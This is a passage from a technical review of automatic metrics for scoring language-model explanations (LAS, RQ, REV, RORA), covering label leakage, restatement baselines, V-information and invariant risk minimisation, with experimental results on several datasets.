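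Chan and colleagues tested simplified versions of both metrics, without the leakage groups of LAS, and found that neither met this requirement reliably. With the RQ-style metric, the model's bare answer raised the evaluator's accuracy by about 18 and 21 percentage points on two versions of CoS-E, but lowered it by about 2 points on e-SNLI. With the LAS-style metric, the gains were about 19, 22 and 9 points. They blame the evaluator's pretraining, its general training on large amounts of text before it learns the task. Pretraining lets the evaluator predict well without the explanation, which obscures how much the explanation contributes. With evaluators that had no pretraining, the bare answer produced gains of about 24 points on both versions of CoS-E and 55 on e-SNLI.

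They also tested the idea on people, who can't set aside their knowledge of English. Five annotators predicted a model's answers to 50 questions, first in plain text and then with every letter shifted one place forward in the alphabet, so that "hello" became "ifmmp". The bare answer improved their accuracy by about 52 percentage points in plain text and 72 in the cipher.

The requirement suits a measure of consistency but not one of explanatory quality, and Chan and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They conclude that texts with the highest possible consistency generally reveal very little about anyone's reasoning, and that future work should move beyond this kind of metric. They therefore disagree with Jiang and colleagues mostly about the score's purpose.

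### Tests with newer evaluators

The T5 models behind these results are tiny by 2026 standards. A stronger evaluator would change the scores even with the same metric, because RQ can't exceed the evaluator's error rate when it answers without the explanation. If an evaluator gets 95% of the questions right without an explanation, no text can get an RQ above 0.05, whether it is a restatement or the best possible explanation.

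Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) ran a related test in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* with newer language models, mainly Qwen-3.5-9B, which has about 40 times as many parameters as T5-Base. The evaluator had to predict the outputs of a text classifier, such as one that assigns people to professions. Its prompt contained examples of the classifier's predictions along with explanations, many of them lists of words describing the concepts the classifier uses. The evaluator then predicted the classifier's outputs for new texts without seeing explanations for those outputs.

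When the class names were visible, explanations made little difference, and the evaluators seemed mostly to solve the classification task themselves. They scored above 0.7 on several datasets from the task description and class names alone. The classifier got half of the test examples wrong, so always giving the correct class would score only 0.5. To reach 0.7, an evaluator also had to reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, without any information about the classifier. The content of the explanations hardly seemed to matter. In a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the dentist class with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry" and another used "Professor" and "Faculty", but both scored 0.712.

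Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class 0" forces the evaluator to use the examples and explanations, but the explanations can then leak the names. Poché and colleagues added a baseline whose only "concept" was the name of the predicted class. For a text that the classifier had assigned to Class 0, the explanation might be "surgeon". The evaluator could then work out what Class 0 meant and classify the new texts by itself. The baseline outscored every other concept method, although it revealed nothing about how the classifier worked. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a synonym could also reveal what a class means. Poché and colleagues recommend including a label-leakage baseline whenever researchers hide the class names.

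Unlike in the earlier tests, the baseline here leaks the meaning of the labels rather than the answer to each test question, and the scores are neither LAS nor RQ. The result still shows that a more capable evaluator doesn't remove the basic weakness. Such an evaluator may even exploit a leak better, since it needs only the name of a class to work out the answers.

Another approach is to withhold explanations at test time, so that a model can't read the answer off them. Pruthi and colleagues train a student model with a teacher model's explanations, then measure how well the student predicts the teacher's outputs without them. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares this approach with the more common one, in which a judge model sees the explanation when it predicts. For explanations that use a template to report which parts of the input mattered most, improvements on the two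 tests were weakly or negatively correlated. A text can therefore help with an immediate prediction without teaching a student anything useful. The study didn't include restatements, though, so leakage may not be the cause of the disagreement.

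## Measuring information beyond the restatement

Researchers can score a vacuous baseline like any other explanation to see where a metric ranks it, as they did with LAS and RQ, or they can build it into a metric as the quantity to subtract. Chen and colleagues take the second approach in REV (Rationale Evaluation with conditional V-information). One evaluator predicts the label from the restatement alone, and another predicts it from the restatement and the explanation together. The score is the difference between the two predictions.

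LAS and RQ compare a prediction from the input x and the explanation r with a prediction from x alone, so an explanation that leaks the label counts as a gain. REV replaces x with the vacuous baseline b in both predictions. Because b already contains the label, an explanation that only repeats the label should gain nothing.

### Usable information

REV is based on V-information, which measures how much a particular kind of reader can learn from a text. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced V-information because Claude Shannon's classical measure of information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. In the paper's example, someone intercepts an opponent's encrypted messages. By Shannon's measure, the messages carry a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because an unlimited reader could decrypt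 them, but a real reader without the key learns almost nothing.

In the new measure, the reader is a set of models V, called a predictive family. Each model f in the set turns a text x into probabilities for the possible labels, and f[x](y) is the probability it gives to the correct label y. The V-entropy is the average loss of the best model in the set:

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of E[ −log f[x](y) ]

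H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the models receive no text. The V-information is the reduction in loss that the text makes possible:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, this equals Shannon's measure. With a smaller set, processing a text can increase the information in it, as decryption does for the intercepted messages. Xu and colleagues also require that any prediction a model in V makes after reading something be available to a model in V that reads nothing. This condition lets models ignore an unhelpful text, so V-information can never be negative.

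Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, extend the measure to single examples. They fine-tune a model twice, once on the texts and once with an empty string in place of every text. A new example's score is the log probability that the first model gives to the correct label minus the log probability that the second model gives to it. A single score can be negative, even though the true average can't, because seeing the text may mislead the model on a particular example even if it helps in general.

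The estimate depends on how well the model is trained. The method assumes that the training and test examples come from the same distribution, and it is more sensitive to overfitting than accuracy is. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four models on language inference, the V-information on test examples was at its lowest by the tenth pass through the training data, while accuracy had dropped only slightly from its peak, because the models gave the correct labels lower probability long before they started predicting wrong ones.

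The framework is still in use. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) says the framework's key strength is that it allows a wide range of comparisons on one scale, bits of usable information.

### Conditioning on a baseline

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) supplied the other component of REV, a way to measure what a source of information adds to a baseline. The paper studies probing, in which researchers train a small classifier on a network's internal representation of a word to test whether the representation encodes a property such as the word's part of speech. Researchers usually trained one classifier on the representation and another on a baseline, such as the word's identity, then subtracted the baseline classifier's accuracy from that of the first.

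This subtraction can mislead. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so the word's identity alone predicts it well. A representation that encoded only the exceptions would do worse than the baseline and get a negative score, although it contains exactly what the baseline lacks. Hewitt and colleagues therefore give the baseline to both classifiers:

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | R, B)

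R now only has to supply the information missing from B. With this change, the measured part-of-speech information in the second contextual layer of ELMo, an early language model, rose from 0.16 to 0.20 bits. In the layer before it, the measurement rose from 0.20 to 0.22 bits, so about half of the apparent difference between the layers came from the baseline.

The same reasoning applies to explanations. REV gives the restatement to both evaluators, so it does not penalise an explanation such as "A woman is a person" for leaving out the answer.

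### The pointwise score

In REV, R is the explanation and B is the restatement. Let g′ be the best model that reads only b, and g the best model that reads r and b. Each entropy is an average of losses, so the contribution of a single example is the loss of g′ minus the loss of g:

REV(x, y, r) = −log g′[b](y) − ( −log g[r, b](y) ) = log g[r, b](y) − log g′[b](y)

The REV score of a test set is the average of its examples' scores. The table shows the calculation for a few invented cases, using natural logarithms.

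| Probability of y from b alone | Probability of y from r and b | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.588 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | −1.609 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.010 |

Chen and colleagues interpret a positive score as new information that supports the label, zero as no information beyond the baseline, and a negative score as a sign that the explanation doesn't support the label. The explanation that supported "office" when the model had answered "desk" scored −4.75. If the logarithms are natural, this explanation cut the evaluator's probability for "desk" by a factor of more than 100.

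Scores have no lower limit, but no explanation can score above −log g′[b](y), the evaluator's loss when given only the restatement.

Both evaluators are copies of T5 Large that Chen and colleagues fine-tune on correct labels. One receives only restatements, and the other receives restatements and human explanations. In both, the restatement replaces the original question.

### Why restatements score near zero

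If r is the vacuous baseline, g receives the same sentence twice and g′ receives it once. Their predictions should be about equal, so the score should be close to zero. It needn't be exactly zero, because g and g′ are trained separately.

REV's low scores for vacuous baselines are therefore no evidence that it measures explanatory quality. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, these scores are low by definition, so REV would produce them even if it scored every other explanation incorrectly. They also contrast these scores with the high ones from LAS and RQ, but that comparison only helps evaluate LAS and RQ.

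A restatement in different words is a better test, since its score doesn't cancel so neatly. Chen and colleagues print several explanations that come close to this, though they didn't run the test systematically. One CoS-E question is about what people might do plenty of when they get together with friends to watch a film, and its label is "have fun". A model's explanation repeated the question as a statement ending in "you might do plenty of fun" and scored 1.47. On ECQA, an explanation that said only that doing housework all day is likely to involve getting tired scored 1.36. Both scores are well above the average for human explanations in either dataset. Other near-restatements scored low, such as 0.09 for the statement that a projectile ball can't hit anything if it's not in motion. These examples show that a text without reasons can score very highly on REV, though they are hand-picked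 and don't show how often this happens.

One possible cause is that g was trained on human explanations, which usually name the label. It may have learned that words shared by the explanation and the restatement tend to be the answer. Repeating the answer in the explanation would then help g predict it, even though b already contains it. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Scores on four datasets

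The evidence for REV has to come from texts other than the baseline. Chen and colleagues computed average scores on ECQA, CoS-E, e-SNLI and QuaRTz. QuaRTz consists of two-choice questions about how one quantity affects another, each paired with a statement of general knowledge that serves as the explanation. They scored human explanations and explanations from three versions of T5 Large. One version explained the correct label, another chose its own label and then explained it, and the third wrote the explanation before the label.

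| Source of the explanation | ECQA | CoS-E | QuaRTz | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, for the correct label | 0.794 | 0.242 | 1.392 | 0.075 |
| Model, for the correct label | 0.781 | 0.405 | 1.370 | 0.008 |
| Model, label first | 0.584 | 0.231 | 1.345 | 0.006 |
| Model, explanation first | 0.560 | 0.120 | 1.017 | 0.005 |

ECQA scored higher than CoS-E, which fits what other researchers found when they read the two datasets. In CoS-E, the model's explanations scored higher than the human ones. Chen and colleagues looked at examples and concluded that the model's explanations usually supported the label but added little, while many human ones were noise. One human explanation for the film question, "When the working day is done", scored −0.27, and it is reasonable for a restatement to score higher than that.

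The e-SNLI scores are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues attribute them to the templates that most human and model explanations in the dataset follow. An explanation such as "A implies B" is almost identical to the vacuous baseline for language inference, so it should score about zero. The remaining human explanations, which have real content, would account for the 0.075.

But good explanations might also score near zero on this dataset. If the evaluator had learned to infer the label from the baseline's connecting phrase, despite the paraphrasing, the highest possible score would be close to zero. The evaluator's accuracy when given only the baseline would help distinguish these two possibilities, but Chen and colleagues don't report it.

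The QuaRTz scores have the opposite problem. An average gain of 1.39 means that the evaluator's average loss from the restatement was at least 1.39. Assigning equal probability to the two answers would give a loss of only 0.69 in natural logarithms. The evaluator did worse than that even though the restatement was supposed to contain the answer. It may not have known what the two options were, or it may have been confidently wrong on many questions. Either way, part of the high score probably reflects the evaluator's poor performance with the restatement rather than the quality of the explanations. Scores from different datasets are therefore an unreliable way to compare the quality of their explanations.

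### Agreement with human ratings

Comparisons within a dataset avoid this problem. Crowd workers rated explanations from the same four sources on 230 ECQA questions and were told to give no credit for restating. They ranked the human explanations first, then the model's explanations for the correct label, then those it generated after predicting a label, and last those it generated before predicting one. REV gives the same order, but LAS and RQ swap the last two.

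REV's advantage over the older metrics in this comparison depends on that one pair, where its scores are 0.584 and 0.560. The difference is small, and Chen and colleagues give no margin of error, but they got the same ranking with three other evaluators (T5 Base, BART Large and GPT-2 Large), which makes a fluke less likely. There is also good reason to expect this ranking, because when the model writes its explanation first, the researchers then pick the most probable label from the options, and that label may not match what the explanation argued for.

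Crowd workers had also judged whether each of the 250 GPT-3 explanations supported its answer. REV's sign (positive or not) matched their judgment in 80% of cases. The signs of LAS and RQ matched it in 35% and 23%, largely because many of their scores are zero.

### Irrelevant sentences and wrong answers

Irrelevant sentences from a knowledge base, such as "Bark is covering", provide stronger evidence than the baselines because their scores don't cancel by construction. For 250 ECQA labels, the irrelevant sentences averaged 0.26 and the human explanations averaged 1.14.

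| Label | Irrelevant sentence | Its score | Score of the human explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| bark | "Bark is covering." | −4.37 | 2.11 |
| monarchy | "Monarchies are countries." | −0.94 | 0.65 |
| driveway | "Driveways are located in cars." | 0.43 | 0.48 |

REV clearly separates the two groups on average, but 0.26 is above zero and higher than the average for human explanations in CoS-E. The driveway sentence is both false and useless, yet it scored almost as high as the human explanation, which was that a driveway is a place near the house where a car can be put. The human explanation is itself little more than a restatement, so the close scores may be due as much to ECQA as to REV.

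REV does not measure whether an explanation is true or whether the label is correct. Chen and colleagues showed this by adding random noise to the model's input, as Wiegreffe and colleagues had done. With moderate noise, the model that chose its label before writing an explanation began to answer wrongly, but its REV scores did not fall, because it generated plausible explanations for its wrong answers. When noise led it to answer "backache" to the housework question, its explanation that a person with backache can't move in a straight line scored 1.33.

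REV scores also don't track accuracy for larger models that reason before they answer. GPT-3 answered 77% of commonsense questions correctly and LaMDA 59%, but LaMDA's explanations scored higher on average, at 0.99 to GPT-3's 0.92. Each model's scores were similar for right and wrong answers. Chen and colleagues consider this desirable because REV is meant to supplement accuracy rather than replace it. A developer who wanted correct explanations would need to check for correctness separately.

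### When the restatement gives away the label

Jiang and colleagues found a more basic fault in REV. It can detect what an explanation adds only if the evaluator's prediction is still uncertain given the restatement. If the evaluator already gives the label a probability of 0.99, no explanation can raise that probability by more than 0.01.

This is normal on StrategyQA, where every answer is true or false. One of its questions is whether there were greater landslides than the 1980 United States presidential election. The answer is true, and Jiang and colleagues use the baseline "There were greater landslides than 1980 United States presidential election." An evaluator can predict the label from that sentence without any information about elections, just by learning that an affirmative statement means "true" and a negated one means "false". The recorded facts, including the margins of Ronald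 Reagan's 1980 victory and Franklin D. Roosevelt's 1936 victory, can then add almost nothing.

Jiang and colleagues scored the same controls with REV as with LAS and RQ, again with T5-Base as the evaluator.

| Explanation | REV, StrategyQA | REV, ECQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | −0.038 | 0.284 |
| Gold with the label appended | 0.145 | 0.271 |
| Vacuous baseline | −0.005 | 0.013 |
| Label alone | 0.147 | −0.010 |

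On StrategyQA, the vacuous baseline scores about zero, as it must. The gold explanations also get no credit, which is the important result. They score slightly lower than the baseline, but the difference is tiny and could easily be noise, especially as the test set has only 229 questions.

Their negative average can't be a true value, because conditional V-information, like the basic kind, is never below zero. An ideal evaluator would ignore the facts if they didn't help, so the negative score must come from imperfect training or from chance differences between the training and test questions. Overfitting is a likely contributor, because StrategyQA is small and several sentences of facts give the evaluator more text to overfit. A slight drop in the evaluator's confidence in the correct answers would lower the score even if none of its answers changed.

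The sentence "The answer is True" scores 0.147 because it removes whatever doubt the restatement had left. If it made the evaluator certain of the label, 0.147 is also the evaluator's average loss from the restatement, which is the highest score any explanation could get. A few mistakes would be enough to produce a loss that large. For example, an evaluator that gave the right label a probability of 0.99 on 97% of the questions and 0.01 on the other 3% would have an average loss of 0.148. In a test set of 229 questions, nearly all the possible improvement would then come from about seven questions where the evaluator had misread the restatement. An explanation can raise the score on those questions by correcting the misreading, and the easiest way to do that is to state the label.

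The gold explanation with the label appended scores 0.145, almost the same as the label alone. The explanation's facts make no visible difference to the score with or without the label, so REV measures little besides leakage on this dataset.

The scores for explanations by language models support the same conclusion. Human raters ranked GPT-4's explanations best, followed by those of GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Flan-T5 Large. Their REV scores are −0.066, −0.083, −0.035 and −0.013, respectively, so REV scores the worst explanations highest and those from the two best models lowest. All four scores are negative and close together, so their order probably means little, and it can't be used to choose between the models.

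### Why ECQA looks better

On ECQA, REV ranks the controls almost exactly as a good metric should. Both gold versions score well above the restatement and the bare label, and appending the label barely changes the score. Jiang and colleagues explain that the evaluator receives only the restatement and the explanation, and that a restatement doesn't determine the label when every question has different answers. For example, "A dog is likely to communicate with another dog with a bark" could answer either how dogs communicate or which animal communicates with a bark. Because the evaluator remains uncertain about the label, an explanation can still add information and raise the score.

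This accounts for the high scores of the gold explanations but not for the low score of the bare label. If the evaluator can't identify which words in the restatement are the answer, "The answer is bark" should identify them and score high. Perhaps the evaluator had to give its answer in a form that depends on the list of options, such as the position of the right one, which neither sentence reveals. Or perhaps an evaluator trained on long explanations made poor use of such a short one. Until someone explains the score of −0.010, it is weak evidence that REV resists leakage on questions of this type.

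Jiang and colleagues report another result that casts doubt on it. When they used the question itself as the explanation, it scored 0.436. They don't name the dataset, but it is probably ECQA, because the remark accompanies their discussion of ECQA and even the label gained only 0.147 on StrategyQA. If so, repeating the question scores about one and a half times as high as a human explanation.

A repeated question should score zero, but REV's evaluators receive the question only as part of the restatement, so its original wording adds useful information. Given "How is a dog likely to communicate with another dog?" and the restatement, an evaluator can identify "bark" as the answer because it appears only in the restatement, even though the explanation gives no reason for it. Repeating only part of the question can instead lower the score below zero. For a question about where to find popcorn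 in a public place, with the label "movie theater", a model's explanation was only that popcorn can be found in a public place. Chen and colleagues report a score of −1.27, possibly because the sentence made "a public place" look like the answer.

Giving the question to both evaluators would remove this fault but bring back the ceiling. An evaluator with both the question and the restatement can work out the label on any dataset, so no explanation could add anything. REV can reward explanations only to the extent that its evaluator fails to find the answer in the restatement, which contains it, and it then rewards whatever helps the evaluator do so. Good explanations often help, which is probably why REV scores agree with human ratings on ECQA. A more capable evaluator might make the problem worse, because it would extract the answer from the restatement more reliably and leave less for the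 explanation to add.

For this reason, Jiang and colleagues drop the vacuous baseline from their own metric's formula. They go back to comparing predictions made from the question alone with predictions made from the question and the explanation, and try to make the evaluator ignore leaked labels instead.

### Limits that the REV paper states

Chen and colleagues list several limits, including that they build b in only one way. The StrategyQA results suggest that building b differently could change the scores a great deal, because the scores depend on how easily the evaluator can read the label from b. Restatements like those Sun and colleagues wrote by hand, which also deny the wrong options, would presumably reveal the label more clearly and lower the score of every explanation.

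The scores also depend on the evaluator. Chen and colleagues tried four evaluators, which all ranked the sources of ECQA explanations in the same order but extracted different amounts of information. T5 Large extracted the most. The gold explanations in ECQA scored 0.794 with T5 Large in Chen and colleagues' paper and 0.284 with T5-Base in Jiang and colleagues' paper. A REV score therefore means little without the name of the evaluator, and scores from different papers aren't comparable.

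Finally, REV depends on the human explanations used to train its evaluator. The evaluator learns from them what an explanation looks like and how to use one. If most of them are templates or noise, as in e-SNLI and CoS-E, it has little chance to learn how a reason supports an answer, and may then score good explanations too low. Chen and colleagues conclude that REV needs high-quality explanations to begin with, which are hardest to find for the tasks where an automatic metric would be most useful.

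## Training the evaluator to ignore a leaked label

Jiang and colleagues keep the question in view and change how the evaluator learns. Their metric, RORA, treats an explanation R as a leaking part, R_L, and a remainder. It is meant to credit only what the remainder adds for a reader who already has the question:

S(R) = H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | X, R without R_L)

A vacuous baseline contains only the question and the leaked label, so it should score about zero, as should a repetition of the question.

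Nobody can cleanly separate the part of a sentence that leaks the label from the part that gives a reason, so RORA leaves the explanation whole and trains the evaluator not to use the leak. The V-information framework allows this because its permitted models always include some that ignore a given part of the text. RORA tries to restrict the evaluator to models that ignore the leak.

### Finding the words that leak

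Jiang and colleagues first train a small model to predict the label from the explanation alone. For StrategyQA, they use FastText, a simple classifier that averages a text's word vectors. For ECQA, where each question has its own answer options, they use a small recurrent network that compares texts with those options. They choose weak models because these can't learn how facts about Chuck Norris and horses lead to an answer, so their correct predictions should come from shortcuts such as the words "true" and "not".

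To find the words behind those predictions, they use integrated gradients, a method from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It starts from an empty input x′, which for text can be a set of word vectors that are all zero, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. Along the way, it measures how strongly the model's output F responds to each element of the input, then adds up the responses:

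IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

The contributions of all the elements sum to F(x) − F(x′), the total change in the prediction. Measuring the response only at the actual input would be simpler, but it can miss the most important word. Once "The answer is True" has made a model certain, small changes to the word "True" hardly affect its output. Measuring along the path from the empty input avoids this problem because the path includes points where the word still affects the output.

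Jiang and colleagues average each word's contribution over the whole dataset and mark every word whose average exceeds a threshold. This treats anything a weak model can use as leakage, which is only roughly right. A word in a good reason may predict the label by itself, and a weak model may fail to detect a subtle paraphrase of the answer.

### Rewriting them for every label

Jiang and colleagues next replace the marked words, using a method adapted from *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020). MiCE was developed for a different purpose, to explain a classifier's prediction by finding a small edit that would change it. For example, a reading-comprehension model predicted that Ann would travel "by train" because a letter promised to meet her at the train station. Editing the letter to mention her home and "on foot" changed the prediction.

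MiCE edits text using a language model that fills in gaps when given a target label. The label strongly affects what the model writes. On film reviews, edits that reversed the classifier's prediction changed about 17% of the words when the gap-filling model was given labels during both training and editing, and about 37% when it was given no labels at either stage.

RORA's gap-filling model, T5-Base, learns to restore the marked words removed from an explanation, given the question, a label and the remaining text. Jiang and colleagues then run it on the dataset once for each possible label, producing one copy per label. In the "false" copy, the model fills the gaps as if every answer were false, so "The answer is True" should become "The answer is False". The questions and correct answers stay the same, so each question appears with one explanation that leaks the correct answer and at least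 one that leaks a wrong answer.

Unlike MiCE, RORA doesn't require the new text to support the new label. If a marked word has little to do with the label, the gap-filling model will usually put the same word back, because it can infer the word from the question and the rest of the explanation. Marking too many words therefore does limited harm, so Jiang and colleagues can set a low threshold without destroying most of the explanation.

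### The penalty and the score

The evaluator trains on all the copies together using invariant risk minimisation (IRM). *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduces the method with pictures of cows and camels. Most cows in the training pictures stand on grass and most camels on sand, so a network can learn to classify the background and then fail on a cow at the beach. If the pictures come from two countries, with 80% of the cows on grass in one and 90% in the other, the link between cows and grass varies but the shape of a cow doesn't. IRM is meant to produce a predictor that is the best available in every environment (here, each country) at once, so the predictor should drop features whose link to the label varies.

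Finding such a predictor exactly is very hard, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty:

total loss = Σ_e [ L_e(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w L_e(w · Φ) at w = 1‖² ]

Here L_e is the evaluator's ordinary loss in environment e, Φ is the evaluator, and w is a number that multiplies its output. The penalty grows with the square of the slope of L_e with respect to w. If the slope is not zero, a slightly larger or smaller w would reduce the loss, which means the evaluator's predictions are underconfident or overconfident in that environment. If the evaluator relies on a feature that is dependable in one environment and misleading in another, its predictions will be underconfident in the first or overconfident in the second. The constant λ, which is 10 in RORA, sets the weight of the penalty. RORA's environments are the copies of the dataset.

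A second model, Θ, learns to predict the label from the question alone. RORA's score for one explanation is then

score(r) = log p_Φ(y | x, r) − log p_Θ(y | x)

and the score for a test set is the average. The test explanations are the originals, without any rewriting. The formula is the ordinary gain in log probability, so all the protection against leakage has to come from the training of Φ.

If there were only two labels and the rewriting were perfect, a leaked word would indicate the correct label exactly half the time in the combined copies, so even ordinary training would not reward an evaluator for using it. The penalty should matter only to the extent that the rewriting fails, for instance where the gap-filling model restores the original "not" regardless of the label it was given.

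### Why deleting the words is not enough

Deleting the marked words and scoring what remains would be simpler, but the remaining words can reveal what was deleted. For example, deleting "did not" from "Napoleon did not win at Waterloo" leaves "win" rather than "won", so the missing words probably included a negation. In pilot experiments, Jiang and colleagues found that models can use such clues. They also suspected that a model might learn the label from which words were missing, since different words signal "true" and "false". Averaging the contributions over the dataset is partly a response to this, and rewriting leaves no gaps.

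Another option is to use the original and masked explanations as the two environments for IRM. Jiang and colleagues show with a small example why this also fails.

| What the evaluator sees | Probability that the answer is true |
|---|---|
| The leaked word "true" | 1 |
| The leaked word "false" | 0 |
| A mask, and a reason that fits the question | 0.9 |
| A mask, and a reason that doesn't fit | 0 |

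An evaluator can copy the leaked word when it is visible and use the reason when the word is masked. No other rule does better in either environment, so IRM does not penalise it. An evaluator that follows this rule still rewards leakage. When the reason fits the question, its average loss is about 0.33 nats with the word masked and zero with the word visible, so a leak adds about 0.33 to the score.

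The mask shows which environment an example comes from, so the evaluator can use a different rule in each. *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) reports the same kind of failure in image classifiers, which avoided the penalty by representing a misleading colour differently in each environment. Rewriting prevents this in RORA because "The answer is False" is an ordinary sentence in every copy, and nothing in the sentence itself shows whether it is original.

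### Results on StrategyQA

The table gives RORA's scores with two evaluators, T5-Base and the larger DeBERTaV3-large. The last column gives scores from an ablation in which Jiang and colleagues remove all the steps that counter leakage and train T5-Base on the original explanations.

| Explanation | RORA, T5-Base | RORA, DeBERTa | No steps against leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 0.115 | 0.381 | 0.121 |
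| Gold with the label appended | 0.119 | 0.348 | 0.673 |
| Vacuous baseline | 0.043 | 0.026 | 0.505 |
| Label alone | 0.038 | 0.024 | 0.673 |
| GPT-4 | 0.283 | 0.474 | 0.501 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.253 | 0.459 | 0.412 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.100 | 0.232 | 0.155 |
| Flan-T5 Large | 0.061 | 0.132 | 0.102 |

RORA puts the four controls in the right order on this dataset, unlike LAS, RQ and REV. The two gold versions score almost the same, well above the restatement and the bare label. The comparison with the ablation is even more convincing, because the steps against leakage remove about 94% of the bare label's score and 91% of the restatement's, but only 5% of the score of the gold facts, which don't state the answer.

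The restatement still gets more than a third of the gold score with T5-Base, probably mostly because the gold score is low. In the ablation, the bare label scores 0.673, presumably close to the maximum for any explanation, and the gold facts score only about a sixth of that. T5-Base seems to be poor at combining facts into an answer. DeBERTa more than triples the gold score and lowers the restatement's, so the ratio between them rises from under 3 to about 15. The two versions also use different thresholds and output the label differently, so model size may not explain the whole difference. The test set is small, and the paper gives no margins of error for these scores.

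GPT-4's explanations score more than twice as high as the gold facts with T5-Base, and about a quarter higher with DeBERTa. The gold facts leave the reader to work out how they fit together, and Jiang and colleagues observe that reasoning that is easy to follow seems to raise the score. Some leakage may also have survived, since one of the model explanations they print ends with "The answer: yes." Without the steps against leakage, GPT-4's explanations and plain restatements would tie at about 0.50.

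### Agreement with raters

RORA ranks the four language models in the same order as the human raters, but so do RQ and the ablation, so this result doesn't show whether RORA protects against leakage. Comparing individual explanations is a more demanding test, in which RORA's scores have a correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings, compared with 0.05 for REV's.

RORA is clearly better than REV on this measure, though a correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the ratings. Part of the agreement may reflect the raters' instructions, which gave no credit for restating the answer. Jiang and colleagues report this correlation only for RORA and REV, so their results don't show whether the steps against leakage improve agreement with raters or the simple gain in log probability would do just as well.

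### The restatement on ECQA

RORA has more trouble with restatements on ECQA.

| Explanation | RORA, ECQA |
|---|---|
| Gold | 1.30 |
| Gold with the label appended | 1.33 |
| CoS-E explanation for the same questions | 0.398 |
| Vacuous baseline | 0.325 |
| Label alone | 0.025 |

The scores are in the right order again, but the restatement gets a quarter of the gold score and about four-fifths of the CoS-E score. Its closeness to CoS-E may be fair, because many CoS-E explanations are near-restatements themselves. The gap between the restatement and the bare label is harder to justify, because neither contains a reason. RORA removes almost all of the effect of "The answer is bark" but leaves part of the effect of "A dog is likely to communicate with another dog with a bark."

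The gap may come from how RORA marks words. On StrategyQA, the same few words leak the label in every explanation, so their average contribution is high. On ECQA, the leaked word changes with the question, and a word such as "bark" appears too rarely for its average over the dataset to be very informative. A restatement also contains many other words from the question, and the small model might respond to any of them. Jiang and colleagues don't discuss the gap, so this is a guess.

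If restatements keep part of their score, some of the 1.30 for gold explanations may also come from leakage. One ECQA question asks which town is known for disco, and the answer is "Rio de Janeiro". The gold explanation repeats that Rio de Janeiro is known for disco and says that New York, Germany and a hotel are not. It also mentions Rio de Janeiro's beaches and facts such as New York's landmarks, but none of this connects Rio de Janeiro with disco. The denials leave Rio de Janeiro as the likely answer by elimination, though no single word in them reveals the answer. Sun and colleagues wrote longer restatements with similar denials, which would show how much of the gold score comes from elimination, but the RORA paper doesn't include them among its controls.

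### Choosing the threshold and the penalty

RORA's protection depends on two settings, which Jiang and colleagues varied on StrategyQA with DeBERTa. Lowering one of them, the threshold for marking words, from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced the restatement's score to about zero. The gold explanation with an appended label also lost its advantage, scoring slightly below the plain gold explanation. For their main results, they used thresholds of 0.01 with T5-Base and 0.005 with DeBERTa, after checking on a small sample of training data that the procedure marked enough words.

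They also tried seven values of λ from 1 to 1,000. Between 1 and 20, the scores of the two gold versions converged, which suggests that the penalty catches leaks that the rewriting misses. Above 100, all scores fell towards zero because the evaluator stopped using the explanations. *DivIL* (2025) describes this general problem as "over-invariance", where a crude penalty can also suppress features that are useful everywhere. Any reason for an answer carries information about that answer, so a training method that penalizes such information too heavily will suppress reasons as well.

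The order of the four language models was stable over a wide range of both settings, but the scores of the controls were not. Someone who applies RORA to a new dataset has to choose the settings without knowing the right scores. They could adjust the settings until restatements score near zero and an appended label makes no difference, but then passing this test would add little credibility to the metric. A fair check would need another kind of leak that was not used in the tuning, such as the denials in ECQA.

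### Doubts about the training method

Research on IRM gives other reasons for caution. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a simplified setting in which the data are a linear mixture of stable and unstable features. It proves that IRM finds the right predictor if there are more environments than dimensions of unstable features, and otherwise relies on unstable features. RORA uses one environment per label, so it has only two on StrategyQA, but an answer can leak in many more than two ways. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) concludes that the penalty version of IRM, which RORA uses, doesn't reliably achieve invariance.

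Results on text are also mixed. According to *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), Dranker and colleagues found in 2021 that IRM improved little on ordinary training for natural language inference outside artificial settings. Jiang and colleagues cite a more hopeful finding from the same work, that IRM may have an advantage when the misleading feature is strong and common and there is plenty of data. The feature is strong and common in the controls, since every restatement leaks the label, but StrategyQA is small. Explanations that leak only occasionally, or in varied wording, could be harder for RORA than the controls were.

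These objections apply less to RORA than to most uses of IRM. Researchers usually have to use the environments their data came from, where the misleading feature may vary only slightly, as with the cows. RORA creates its environments by reversing the leak, which is a much larger change. The theory still doesn't guarantee that RORA works, but the ablation shows that the whole procedure removed most of the leakage in at least one case. It doesn't show how much of that was due to IRM, because Jiang and colleagues removed the marking, rewriting and penalty together.

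### Costs and blind spots

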